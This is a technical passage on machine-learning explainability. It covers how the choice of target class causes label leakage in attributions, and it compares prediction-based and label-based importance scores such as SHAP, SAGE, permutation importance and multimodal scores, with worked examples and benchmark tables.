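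They give the example of a hospital discharge summary that includes the words "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" is short for "patient"). Suppose the patient's chance of readmission, given the whole summary, is 55%. The word "denies" makes readmission less likely, so an explanation of "readmitted" may leave it out. A reader who sees "chest pain" without "denies" might think the chance is 80%.

The same thing happens with the cat. A is the top source for the true class, and A alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for both sources together.

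Jethani and colleagues use a small example to prove that leakage is possible. One feature, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other, x₂, is always 1/2. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2, and otherwise 0. The explanation may show only one feature. It shows x₁ if x₁ favours the label that occurred, and otherwise x₂, which favours neither label.

Suppose x₁ is 0.2, so the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label is 0, the explanation shows x₁, and the label's probability is 0.65, the same as with both features. If the label is 1, the explanation shows x₂, and the label's probability rises from 0.35 to 0.5. The true label's probability is never lower than with both features and is sometimes higher, so its average log-probability is higher with one feature than with two (−0.52 instead of −0.65 when x₁ is 0.2). This is Lemma 1 in the paper.

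Explaining the predicted class prevents this on average (Lemma 2). The model computes the predicted class from the input, so the choice of which features to show also depends only on the input. By the *data processing inequality*, nothing computed from the input can contain more information about the label than the input itself. So the average log-probability of the true label can't be higher with the selected features than with all of them.

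The predicted class can still look too likely in individual cases (Lemma 3). The proof uses three classes and two features that are each 0 or 1. Class 1 is certain when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Otherwise, its probability is 0.5, and the other two classes share the rest. An ideal model therefore always predicts class 1. The explanation shows x₁ when x₁ = 1, and x₂ otherwise.

| x₁ and x₂ | How often | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 given both | Probability given the feature shown |
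|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40% | x₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0 | 40% | x₁ | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The explanation makes class 1 look too likely in half of all cases. The mean of the last column, weighted by how often each case occurs, is also too high, at 0.74 instead of 0.70. This doesn't contradict Lemma 2, which concerns the log-probability of the true label. That measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, such as the 0.9 in the last row.

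Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the risk of death at 52%. If the highlights explain only "death", the clinician may miss findings that suggest survival, which could affect the patient's care.

All of this depends on hiding the low scores. A reader who sees a negative score for "denies" learns that the word counts against readmission. Jethani and colleagues recommend looking at the explanations for all the classes, but doubt that busy users will.

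### Explaining the whole distribution

Their alternative is a *distribution-aware* method, which looks for inputs that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to what they are with the full input. The simplest version, SHAP-KL, uses Shapley values with a different value function:

v(S) = −KL( p(all sources) ‖ p(S) ).

Here p(S) is the distribution over classes when only the sources in S are present. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p(c) log[ p(c)/q(c) ], which is 0 when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. A source gets a high score if adding it brings the probabilities closer to their final values.

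In the example, A gets 0.08 and B gets 0.19. A's score comes almost entirely from the order in which B is added first, because A then corrects an excessive confidence in "dog". On its own, A pushes the model too far towards "cat", leaving the probabilities about as far from the final ones as they were at the start.

These scores also equal a weighted average of the Shapley values for each class's log-probability, where each weight is the probability that the model gives that class with the full input. The true label plays no part in the weights, so it can't leak on average. However, the scores no longer show which class a source favours. A and B both get positive scores, although A favours "cat" and B favours "dog".

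SHAP-KL does not remove the overconfidence in every case either. Its top source is B, and B alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.59. B is still the better choice if a user can see only one source, since A alone would give "dog" 0.24.

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, keep the direction by giving each source a whole distribution instead of a number. In the example, A's distribution over cat, dog and fox would be (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and B's would be (0.15, 0.69, 0.15). Multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the model's output. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only such division that is linear, symmetric and efficient in the geometry they use for probabilities. However, a user has more numbers to read, which may matter with hundreds of classes.

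### Ten methods on three clinical datasets

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three tasks: detecting right bundle branch block, a heart conduction fault, from electrocardiograms; grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from retinal images; and using discharge summaries to predict readmission within 30 days. The text task did not include Grad-CAM, which is for convolutional networks, or REAL-X, which failed to train.

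They used a measure called *iAUC*, the area under an inclusion curve. For each test case, they kept the n% of inputs that an attribution method scored highest, masked the rest and recorded the log-probability of the true label. The iAUC is the average of these log-probabilities over test cases and over n from 0 to 100. Values closer to 0 are better.

The log-probabilities came from a second model, or *surrogate*, trained on inputs with random parts masked so that it could handle incomplete ones. The surrogate was about as accurate as the original model on full inputs. But it may use different inputs from the original model, so iAUC measures how well the selected inputs predict the label. A method could get a high score by selecting informative inputs that the original model doesn't use.

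When the class-dependent methods explained the true class, many of them used only some of the inputs yet beat the full input on all three datasets. This could be leakage, or the surrogate might work better with fewer inputs. The distribution-aware methods helped to distinguish between these explanations. In theory they can't beat the full input, so any improvement over it must come from errors in the surrogate. SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, each beat the full input slightly on one dataset, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause.

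They then repeated the comparison with the predicted class as the target, which gave these iAUC values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method | What it explains | Electrocardiograms | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution | −0.075 (−0.081 to −0.071) | −1.400 (−1.419 to −1.386) | −0.634 (−0.638 to −0.631) |
| REAL-X | Distribution | −0.068 (−0.075 to −0.064) | −1.879 (−1.897 to −1.855) | Not run |
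| SHAP-KL | Distribution | −0.073 (−0.080 to −0.066) | −1.596 (−1.619 to −1.578) | −0.618 (−0.623 to −0.613) |
| FastSHAP | Predicted class | −0.088 (−0.097 to −0.082) | −1.851 (−1.879 to −1.825) | −0.627 (−0.632 to −0.623) |
| Grad-CAM | Predicted class | −0.069 (−0.076 to −0.064) | −1.988 (−2.018 to −1.962) | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | Predicted class | −0.128 (−0.141 to −0.117) | −1.443 (−1.461 to −1.422) | −0.635 (−0.638 to −0.632) |
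| LIME | Predicted class | −0.095 (−0.103 to −0.087) | −1.594 (−1.609 to −1.571) | −0.614 (−0.620 to −0.609) |
| SHAP | Predicted class | −0.097 (−0.106 to −0.089) | −1.598 (−1.612 to −1.565) | −0.615 (−0.621 to −0.608) |
| SHAP with the surrogate | Predicted class | −0.095 (−0.105 to −0.085) | −1.623 (−1.650 to −1.597) | −0.614 (−0.618 to −0.607) |
| SmoothGrad | Predicted class | −0.130 (−0.143 to −0.120) | −1.718 (−1.742 to −1.695) | −0.634 (−0.637 to −0.631) |

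The distribution-aware methods did better on average for electrocardiograms and retinal images, and worse for discharge summaries. Only retinal images had a clear winner, FastSHAP-KL, whose interval lies entirely above that of the runner-up, integrated gradients. On electrocardiograms, REAL-X and Grad-CAM are practically tied. On discharge summaries, the intervals for LIME, both versions of SHAP and SHAP-KL all overlap. REAL-X came first on one dataset and next to last on another, so the particular method mattered at least as much as the target.

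The comparison also favours distribution-aware methods by design. Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the true labels, the explanation with the highest possible iAUC is distribution-aware. The distribution-aware methods they tested don't maximise iAUC directly, so other methods can still score higher. Even so, a high iAUC isn't independent evidence that explaining the distribution is more useful to people, and the researchers leave the effect on human decisions to future work.

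In a further check on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and the surrogate version of SHAP scored −1.461. This is the cleanest comparison because the two methods differ only in the target.

A single ranking can't always give the best set of features at every size. Suppose x₁ and x₂ together determine the label but predict it poorly separately, while x₃ alone almost determines it. The best single feature is x₃, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. No ranking can give both, because its top two features must include its top feature.

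Jethani and colleagues also defend class-specific scores. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop a bacterium from growing, and have no interest in evidence for the other classes. The class of interest is the same for every molecule, whatever its true label or prediction. Jethani and colleagues don't know how best to evaluate such an explanation, since iAUC is unsuitable.

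### Leakage without the true label

An explanation can also reveal the label through which inputs it selects, regardless of their content. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, found this in L2X and INVASE. These methods train one network to select inputs and another to predict the label from the selection, so the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of inputs. On images of handwritten digits, the selector could pick a single black background pixel whose position let the predictor identify the digit with over 90% accuracy.

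Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call an explanation *encoding* if its selection of inputs carries information about the label beyond the values of those inputs. In their medical example, an explanation shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and their hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither feature is related to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

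In a subtler case, the label depends on three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it equals b with 90% probability. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never c. A reader who sees only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, while one who also knows that a is shown only when c is 1 can reach 90%.

This explanation uses no true labels, so Lemma 2 applies to it, but it still hides an input that matters. In real data, c might be a blood test for heart damage that determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative.

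Existing evaluation measures often fail to detect encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH, which examine what the unselected inputs still reveal, can give an encoding explanation their best possible score. EVAL-X, which uses a surrogate like the one behind iAUC, gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. But it can rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't when neither is optimal. In the coin example, it scores the explanation that hides c higher than one that always shows c.

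*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already exploited this weakness. It built explanations of film reviews from little more than the model's predicted labels. EVAL-X's surrogate reached 83.7% accuracy with only ten words per review. Puli and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, STRIPE-X, which adds a penalty for encoding. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for film reviews.

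The problem with L2X and INVASE is also more general than the 2021 paper showed. That paper's proofs covered only tasks that had no more classes than input features and whose labels came from a decision tree with branches that used different features. *Hide&Seek* (2026) drops both restrictions. Any feature that determines how the label depends on the other inputs, like c in the coin example, can be enough for these methods to leak.

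### Explaining errors

Many studies of attribution methods explain the true class or use only correctly classified examples. Cai objects that using the true class mixes the model's accuracy into the evaluation of the explanation. Suppose a test hides the pixels a heat map highlights and measures how far the probability of the true class falls. If the model gave that class a probability of 0.01, the fall can't exceed 0.01, however good the heat map is. The same explainer would therefore tend to score worse on a less accurate model.

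The choice of target class can affect many heat maps. In Cai's experiments, ResNet-18 correctly classifies 69.76% of the 50,000 test images and ResNet-152 correctly classifies 78.32%. With the true class as the target, about 30% of the heat maps for ResNet-18 and 22% of those for ResNet-152 would explain a class that the network did not predict.

In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The heat map for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail, whereas the maps for correctly classified sharks cover the whole body. Cai suggests that the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead caused the error. This is only a hypothesis, because the map shows where the evidence was but not why it counted towards "hammerhead". Still, it gives a developer something to test, which a map for "tiger shark" would not. Cai therefore explains the predicted class, an approach that also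 needs no labels.

Researchers can avoid the choice by studying only correct predictions, where the predicted class and the true class are the same, but their results may not hold for errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed people only the top-scoring words of a text and asked them to guess its category. Like most studies, theirs began with correctly classified texts, 100 from each of two datasets, but they then repeated the test with 100 misclassified ones.

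| Texts whose true label people recognised from five words, out of 100 | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 74 | 21 |
| Film reviews, random words | 25 | 19 |
| News items, integrated gradients | 79 | 50 |
| News items, random words | 46 | 15 |

The drop on misclassified texts doesn't show that integrated gradients work badly on them. If the model classified a negative review as positive, a faithful explanation should show the words that misled it, and those may mislead people too. Lu and colleagues interpret the drop this way. The drop for random words also suggests that the misclassified texts were harder to begin with. People could answer "I don't know", so a low count doesn't show how many of them made the same mistake as the model.

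The class being explained can affect a test's result even when the model makes no errors. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used eight artificial datasets in which the relevant part of each signal was known. Attributions for class 1 matched those parts better in seven datasets, but when the test altered the highlighted parts and measured the effect on the model's output, class 0 scored better in six. An average over both classes would hide this disagreement.

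Some studies now look at errors separately. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for correctly classified images and for failures. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) produces short phrases instead of heat maps, and tests them on 100 misclassified images per model. When a model labelled a jay "little blue heron", the method returned "wetland habitat". Most herons in the training images were in wetlands, so the background probably caused the error.

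Removing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) studied a network that labels every pixel of an image. The network had labelled a cow as a horse, and their method traced the error to the road around the animal. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly.

When the true label is available, it is a natural foil. For misclassified news texts, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* searches for the longest selection of words from which the model predicts the true label. The words left out are the ones that led the model to the wrong label. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) similarly alters an image classifier's internal features until the prediction becomes correct, then compares the features before and after. Features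 that became weaker supported the wrong class, and those that became stronger support the right one.

This is harder to do with language models, because an error may develop over many tokens and there may be many correct alternatives. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first wrong token in each failed answer and a replacement that would let the model continue correctly. They then used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the words of the prompt.

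They collected 926 failures on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and work as an agent. Only about a fifth had a suitable pair of tokens, partly because the replacement token had to lead to a correct answer and the model had to clearly prefer the wrong one. The models were also small, with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Even among the failures with a suitable pair, the scores were informative for only some.

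## Crediting an input for the prediction or for its accuracy

An attribution that explains the true class is close to a measure of accuracy. The *log loss*, a common error measure for classifiers, is −log p(true class), so an input that raises the log-probability of the true class lowers the loss by the same amount. But a developer who wants to know which inputs make a model accurate usually needs one score per input for a whole dataset. Some of these scores need labels and others don't, and the two kinds can disagree completely for a poor model.

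### From one example to a dataset

*Permutation importance* is the simplest label-based score. To compute it for one input:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and record the average loss.
2. Shuffle that input's values among the examples, leaving everything else in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.

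In symbols, the permutation importance of input j is

E[ L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(y, f(x)) ],

where E is the average over the data, L is the loss, y is the true label, x̃ⱼ is the shuffled value and x₋ⱼ stands for all the other inputs. This is leave-one-out with the average loss as the target and another example's value as the stand-in.

The Shapley formula can also divide up the loss. For one example with label y, the value function is

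v(S) = L(f_∅, y) − L(f_S, y).

Here f_S is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their values and the others vary as they do in the data, and f_∅ is its average output over the whole dataset. So v(S) is how much the inputs in S reduce the error on this example. An input with a negative Shapley value increased the error, on average over the orders in which the inputs can be added.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, average these values over the data and call the result SAGE, for *Shapley additive global importance*. The scores sum to the model's total improvement over always predicting its own mean output. A program can estimate them without explaining each example separately, by drawing a new example for every random order of the inputs. In their tests, explaining the examples one by one took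 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs.

The prediction-based counterpart is *mean absolute SHAP*:

(1/N) × Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|,

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the ordinary SHAP value of input j for the model's output on example i, and N is the number of examples. The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. The result is on the scale of the model's output, as *xplainfi* points out, while the other two scores are in units of loss, so it makes sense to compare their rankings but not their sizes.

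### A model that adds noise to the right answer

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The label is x₁, but the model outputs x₁ + x₂.

The output is a sum of independent terms, so the SHAP values are x₁ and x₂. Each is a standard normal variable, so both inputs have a mean absolute SHAP value of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

For permutation importance, let the loss be the squared error. The model's error is x₂, so its average loss is 1. After x₁ is shuffled, the error is the sum of three independent terms and the average loss is 3, so the importance of x₁ is 2. After x₂ is shuffled, the error is a different random number with the same variance, so the average loss is still 1 and the importance of x₂ is 0.

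SAGE requires the loss for every subset:

| Inputs present | Model's output | Average squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

x₁ adds 1 and x₂ subtracts 1 whichever comes first, so their SAGE values are 1 and −1.

The readings for x₁ are 0.80, 2 and 1. It moves the output, shuffling it makes the model less accurate, and including it reduces the error. The readings for x₂ are 0.80, 0 and −1. It moves the output just as much, but its actual values are no more useful to the model than random ones, and the model would be more accurate if it averaged x₂ out.

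Permutation importance and SAGE score x₂ differently because they replace it differently. Shuffling swaps one set of random numbers for another, so the noise stays. SAGE compares x₂ with an average over its possible values, which removes the noise. A permutation importance of 0 is ambiguous because an input that the model doesn't use would also score 0. Mean absolute SHAP would be 0 for an unused input, but it is 0.80 for x₂.

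Neither label-based score shows whether x₂ carries information about the label. To measure this, Covert and colleagues define a second value function, which uses the best possible model for each subset of inputs instead of the given model. It gives scores of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. So x₂ carries no information about the label, even though it changes this model's predictions and makes them worse.

The two kinds of score differ only because one of them uses the label. If the model's own output replaces the label in the SAGE calculation, x₁ and x₂ each score 1, an equal split of the output's variance of 2. Covert and colleagues show that the two versions give the same scores only when the loss is squared error and the model always outputs the label's expected value given the inputs. They also prove that SAGE values can't be negative for an ideal model under squared error or log loss, so the −1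 is a sign of a faulty model.

Scores for a single example can be misleading. The loss-based Shapley values for one example are x₁² − x₁x₂ for x₁ and x₁x₂ − x₂² for x₂. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5, the model outputs 1.5, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.25. x₂ gets a positive score because 0.5 happens to be closer to the label than the mean prediction of 0 is. Its score is positive whenever x₂ lies between 0 and x₁, which is a quarter of the time.

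### Why overfitting produces this pattern

A model *overfits* when it learns coincidences in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the labels also contain random noise with a variance of 1, and in a small training set this noise happens to equal x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ then fits the training data perfectly, but on new data the noise no longer equals x₂.

| | x₁, training data | x₂, training data | x₁, new data | x₂, new data |
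|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Mean absolute SHAP is the same throughout because the model is the same. The label-based scores show the problem only on data that the model wasn't trained on.

Real coincidences are less complete but have the same effect. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, trained random forests on 120 examples whose labels were independent of all five inputs. Inputs with many possible values still got inflated global SHAP scores, because they give a decision tree more opportunities to find a chance pattern. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, the ID number had the second-largest SHAP value for one passenger.

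Loecher treats this as a bias in SHAP, which is fair if the aim is to find out what affected survival. But the scores may describe the forest quite accurately, since the forest had learned to use ID numbers.

His remedy starts by training two forests on separate samples and computing SHAP values from both for the same examples. In a simulation with one informative input, the two forests' SHAP values for that input agreed closely, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect linear relation). For the other four inputs, R² was at most 0.05. This comparison detects overfitting without measuring loss, but training the second forest still requires labelled data.

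Label-based scores can also reveal faults that arise after training. Covert and colleagues took a model that predicts the outcome of a bank's marketing calls and corrupted one input at a time in the test data. When they moved every month forward by one, or recorded the length of the call in seconds instead of minutes, the SAGE value of the corrupted input changed noticeably.

For accurate models, permutation importance may be enough, and it takes less compute than SAGE. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of inputs and measured how well the summed scores of the included inputs correlated with each model's loss. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of five datasets, but its correlation never differed from that of permutation importance by more than 0.003.

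### Accuracy scores for whole modalities

Researchers who study models that combine text, images and sound also have to choose whether to credit an input for the prediction or for the prediction's accuracy. The input they credit is usually a whole *modality*, such as all the text or the entire image.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, apply permutation importance to modalities, with accuracy in place of loss. The perceptual score of modality M is

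[ accuracy with all modalities − accuracy with M taken from a random other example ] / Z.

They suggest two choices for Z. One is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps compare different tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which keeps a stronger model from scoring higher simply because its accuracy can drop further.

Gat and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, such as the early system BUTD and the larger transformer LXMERT, as well as models that hold conversations about images or interpret social situations in videos. Newer, more accurate models tended to have lower perceptual scores for the image than older ones, so some of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from better guesses based on the text. In SocialIQ, the social dataset, the tone of a candidate answer often revealed whether it was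 correct.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, objected that this score measures a modality only in the presence of all the others. Their alternative, which has a confusingly similar name to SHAP, uses Shapley values with accuracy as the value function. For an image and a text, the image's score is

[ V(image, text) − V(text) + V(image) − V(neither) ] / [ 2 × V(image, text) ],

where V is the accuracy with those modalities present. Zeros replace a single missing modality, and V(neither) is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A separate *cooperation* score measures what the two modalities achieve only together: V(image, text) − V(image) − V(text) + V(neither).

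Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on three datasets. These are the results for the version that joins the two modalities at the start, with the scores as percentages of the model's accuracy:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | First source | Second source | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets with images | 95.01 | Image: 0.52 | Text: 64.40 | 1.04 |
| Sentiment of video clips | 80.22 | Audio: −0.01 | Transcript: 11.46 | −0.02 |
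| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.47 | Premise: 21.34 | Hypothesis: 38.25 | 42.52 |

The image and the audio added almost nothing to accuracy. The transcript's score is low because always answering "positive" is right 71.04% of the time, which leaves little for either modality to add. In the sentence task, each source gets 21.26, half of the cooperation. That is nearly the premise's whole score, so the premise was useful almost only in combination with the hypothesis.

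They also divided the perceptual score by where the replacement came from, much as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays. Replacing a tweet's text with one of the same sentiment did not reduce accuracy, while using one of a different sentiment reduced it by 97.34% of its original value. In the sentence task, even replacing a hypothesis with another from the same class reduced accuracy by 42.42%, since a hypothesis has to fit its own premise. The average over all replacements does not show the difference between same-class and different-class replacements.

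### The case for ignoring accuracy

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue that measures of how much a model relies on a modality should not depend on accuracy. A model that answers a question wrongly with the image usually also answers it wrongly without the image. The difference in accuracy is then 0, so the image gets a score of 0 even though the model may have relied on it and misread it.

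Their own score uses only the output. They compute a Shapley value φⱼ for each word token and each patch of the image, then take the text's share of the total:

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φⱼ| / ( Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ| ).

The image's share, V-SHAP, is the remainder. Longer texts would tend to get larger totals, so Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens.

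Their objection is correct for accuracy but not for all label-based scores. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the true one a probability of 0.4 without the image and 0.1 with it. The model is wrong both times, so the accuracy difference is 0, but adding the image raises the log loss by log 4, or 1.39. A loss-based score would show that the image affected the prediction and made it worse.

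Parcalabescu and Frank also describe a model that judges whether a picture and a sentence match. Given a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a cat, it correctly answers "no". It will probably answer "no" without the photograph too, so the photograph gets a score of 0 even though the model used it. Here the score is 0 more because of what replaces the photograph than because of the label. If the output hardly changes when the photograph is removed, a leave-one-out score based on the output alone will also be close to 0. MM-SHAP can do better because it also hides words. With "cat" hidden, the rest of the sentence may fit the photograph.

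They tested six image-and-text models: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. The tasks were two sets of questions about images, matching images with sentences, and VALSE, a harder matching benchmark in which a wrong caption differs from the right one by a word or phrase. On VALSE, the average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF versions. Earlier studies had each found that all the models they tested favoured the same modality, but the studies disagreed about which one.

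The two kinds of score largely agree about LXMERT on question answering, where both put text slightly ahead of images. Gat and colleagues' method gives perceptual scores of 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, so text's share of the two is 56%. LXMERT's T-SHAP on question answering was 51.5%. Parcalabescu and Frank reject the conclusion that LXMERT favours text, but the 41.9% they cite, given above, is for matching captions.

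### What a share leaves out

A score that ignores accuracy can't show whether a source helped. In the earlier example, if x₁ were a text and x₂ an image, MM-SHAP would on average give each 50%, even though the text would supply the entire answer and the image would only make the prediction less accurate.

MM-SHAP's own results show the same limitation. LXMERT correctly ranked 69.2% of pairs in one set of VALSE counting examples, but only 42.6% in a set designed to catch models that prefer small numbers. Its T-SHAP barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength because the score is meant to be independent of accuracy, but a developer watching only T-SHAP would have missed the failure. They recommend reporting accuracy alongside T-SHAP, although a single accuracy figure doesn't show which modality caused the failure.

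Because T-SHAP is a ratio, it also doesn't show how large the effects are. If every Shapley value were a thousand times smaller, the shares would be unchanged. One version of ALBEF, fine-tuned to answer questions, classified practically every picture-sentence pair as a match, including all the mismatched ones. It still had a T-SHAP of 64.1% on correctly matched photographs and captions. That number describes small shifts in probability, which almost never changed the answer.

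### Modality studies since 2025

Both approaches remain in use. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) extends MM-SHAP to models that generate text by summing the absolute Shapley values over every generated token. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) measures how much speech recognition systems depend on sound and on video of the speaker, and states that its scores are unrelated to correctness.

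For questions about videos, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports each modality's share of the total attribution and its average score per feature, because the share tends to favour modalities with many features. It also separates the scores for the correct answer from those for the wrong options. This uses the label to choose which output to explain, but the scores still divide up that output, not the model's error.

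By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes predictive performance as the typical value function when the players are modalities. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses accuracy as the value function, and corrupts modalities instead of removing them. Audio had a negative Shapley value in seven of the ten video, audio and text models it covers, meaning that corrupting the audio made these seven more accurate on average. For Gemini 2.0 on real data, the values were 0.09 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.26 for text. Audio's share of the absolute scores would have shown that it had a large influence, but not that it lowered accuracy.

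A score near zero can also be an average of different effects. *Lluna* (2026) reports exact Shapley values in nats, the unit of log loss, for a model that accepts any subset of its modalities. On one task, subtitles had an average score of −0.007, although their interactions with audio and with video were both positive, at about 0.029. This means subtitles contributed more when either was present than when it was absent.

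### Reading the two kinds together

Each kind of score leaves something out, so it helps to compute both on the same data and to replace absent inputs the same way for each.

| Prediction-based score | Label-based score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Positive | The source moves the output, mostly towards the right answer |
| Large | Near zero | The source moves the output, but its help and harm cancel out, or the replacement is as noisy as the source |
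| Large | Negative | The source misleads the model |
| Near zero | Near zero | The model hardly uses the source, which may still carry information about the label |
| Near zero | Clearly positive or negative | Small changes in the output are tipping close decisions, which can happen when the target is accuracy |

A label-based score alone doesn't distinguish the second row from the fourth. This matters for a study of *trajectory prediction*, the task of forecasting where a pedestrian, car or player will go next. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models use nearby people and vehicles, as their developers claimed. They computed Shapley values of the prediction error. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target in the model's graph of the scene, and removed the target's own past by replacing it with a motionless one.

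The neighbours change from scene to scene, so an average for each one would mean little. Makansi and colleagues took the highest neighbour score in each scene and averaged it over scenes. On three standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, this average was almost zero, and a random neighbour inserted from elsewhere scored about as high as the real ones. On SportVU, which records basketball games, neighbours mattered a great deal. Removing all of them raised the average distance error of the model Trajectron++ from 4.86 to 6.62, compared with a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 on the pedestrian dataset ETH-UCY.

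Makansi and colleagues conclude that on the standard datasets the models use only the target's own past. The scores show only that neighbours didn't make the predictions more accurate. The neighbours might still have changed the predictions, as x₂ does in the earlier example. Taking the highest score in each scene makes this less likely. If several neighbours had pushed the forecast in random directions, at least one would often have made it more accurate, and the average would have been clearly above zero. A prediction-based score would have measured directly whether neighbours changed the predictions.

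A low score doesn't prove that pedestrians ignore each other, because the model may have failed to learn how they influence each other. If that influence is known to exist, a score of zero points to a fault in the model.

### Credit for inputs the model does not use

SAGE has its own problem with related inputs, because it can credit one that the label does not depend on. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and a label that depended only on the first. SAGE gave both inputs positive scores.

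SAGE can credit an input the model never uses because of how it fills in absent inputs. Covert and colleagues define it by averaging the model's output over the distribution of the absent inputs given the values of the present ones. Suppose the label and the model's output both equal x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. When only x₂ is present, the average output is 0.6x₂, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.64. Adding x₂ first therefore reduces the error by 0.36, while adding it after x₁ changes nothing because the error is already zero. SAGE averages over the two orders, so x₂ gets 0.18 and x₁ gets 0.82.

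Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that a score should be zero exactly when an input adds no information about the label beyond what the other inputs provide. *Conditional* SAGE, the version just described, does not meet this standard. Under their assumptions, *marginal* SAGE does. It fills in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, so in the example, x₂ alone would leave the average output at 0. As a result, x₂ would score 0 and x₁ would score 1.

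Covert and colleagues had already acknowledged that unused inputs can get a score, which they said may sometimes be desirable. For instance, a lending model might use postcodes but not race. Marginal SAGE would give race a score of zero even if postcodes closely track it, which could wrongly reassure a regulator. They also used marginal sampling in their experiments because it is easier to compute, so the objection applies to SAGE as they defined it but not to the version they ran. Marginal sampling can also create combinations of inputs that never occur in real data.

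A related dispute concerns permutation importance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives an example in which x₂ is a copy of x₁, the label is unrelated to both, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is always 0 on real data. Shuffling x₁ makes the two inputs differ and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets an importance of 2 despite being unrelated to the label. The guide concludes that a non-zero score doesn't imply any association with the label, and that the method is unsuitable for determining whether an input adds information beyond the others.

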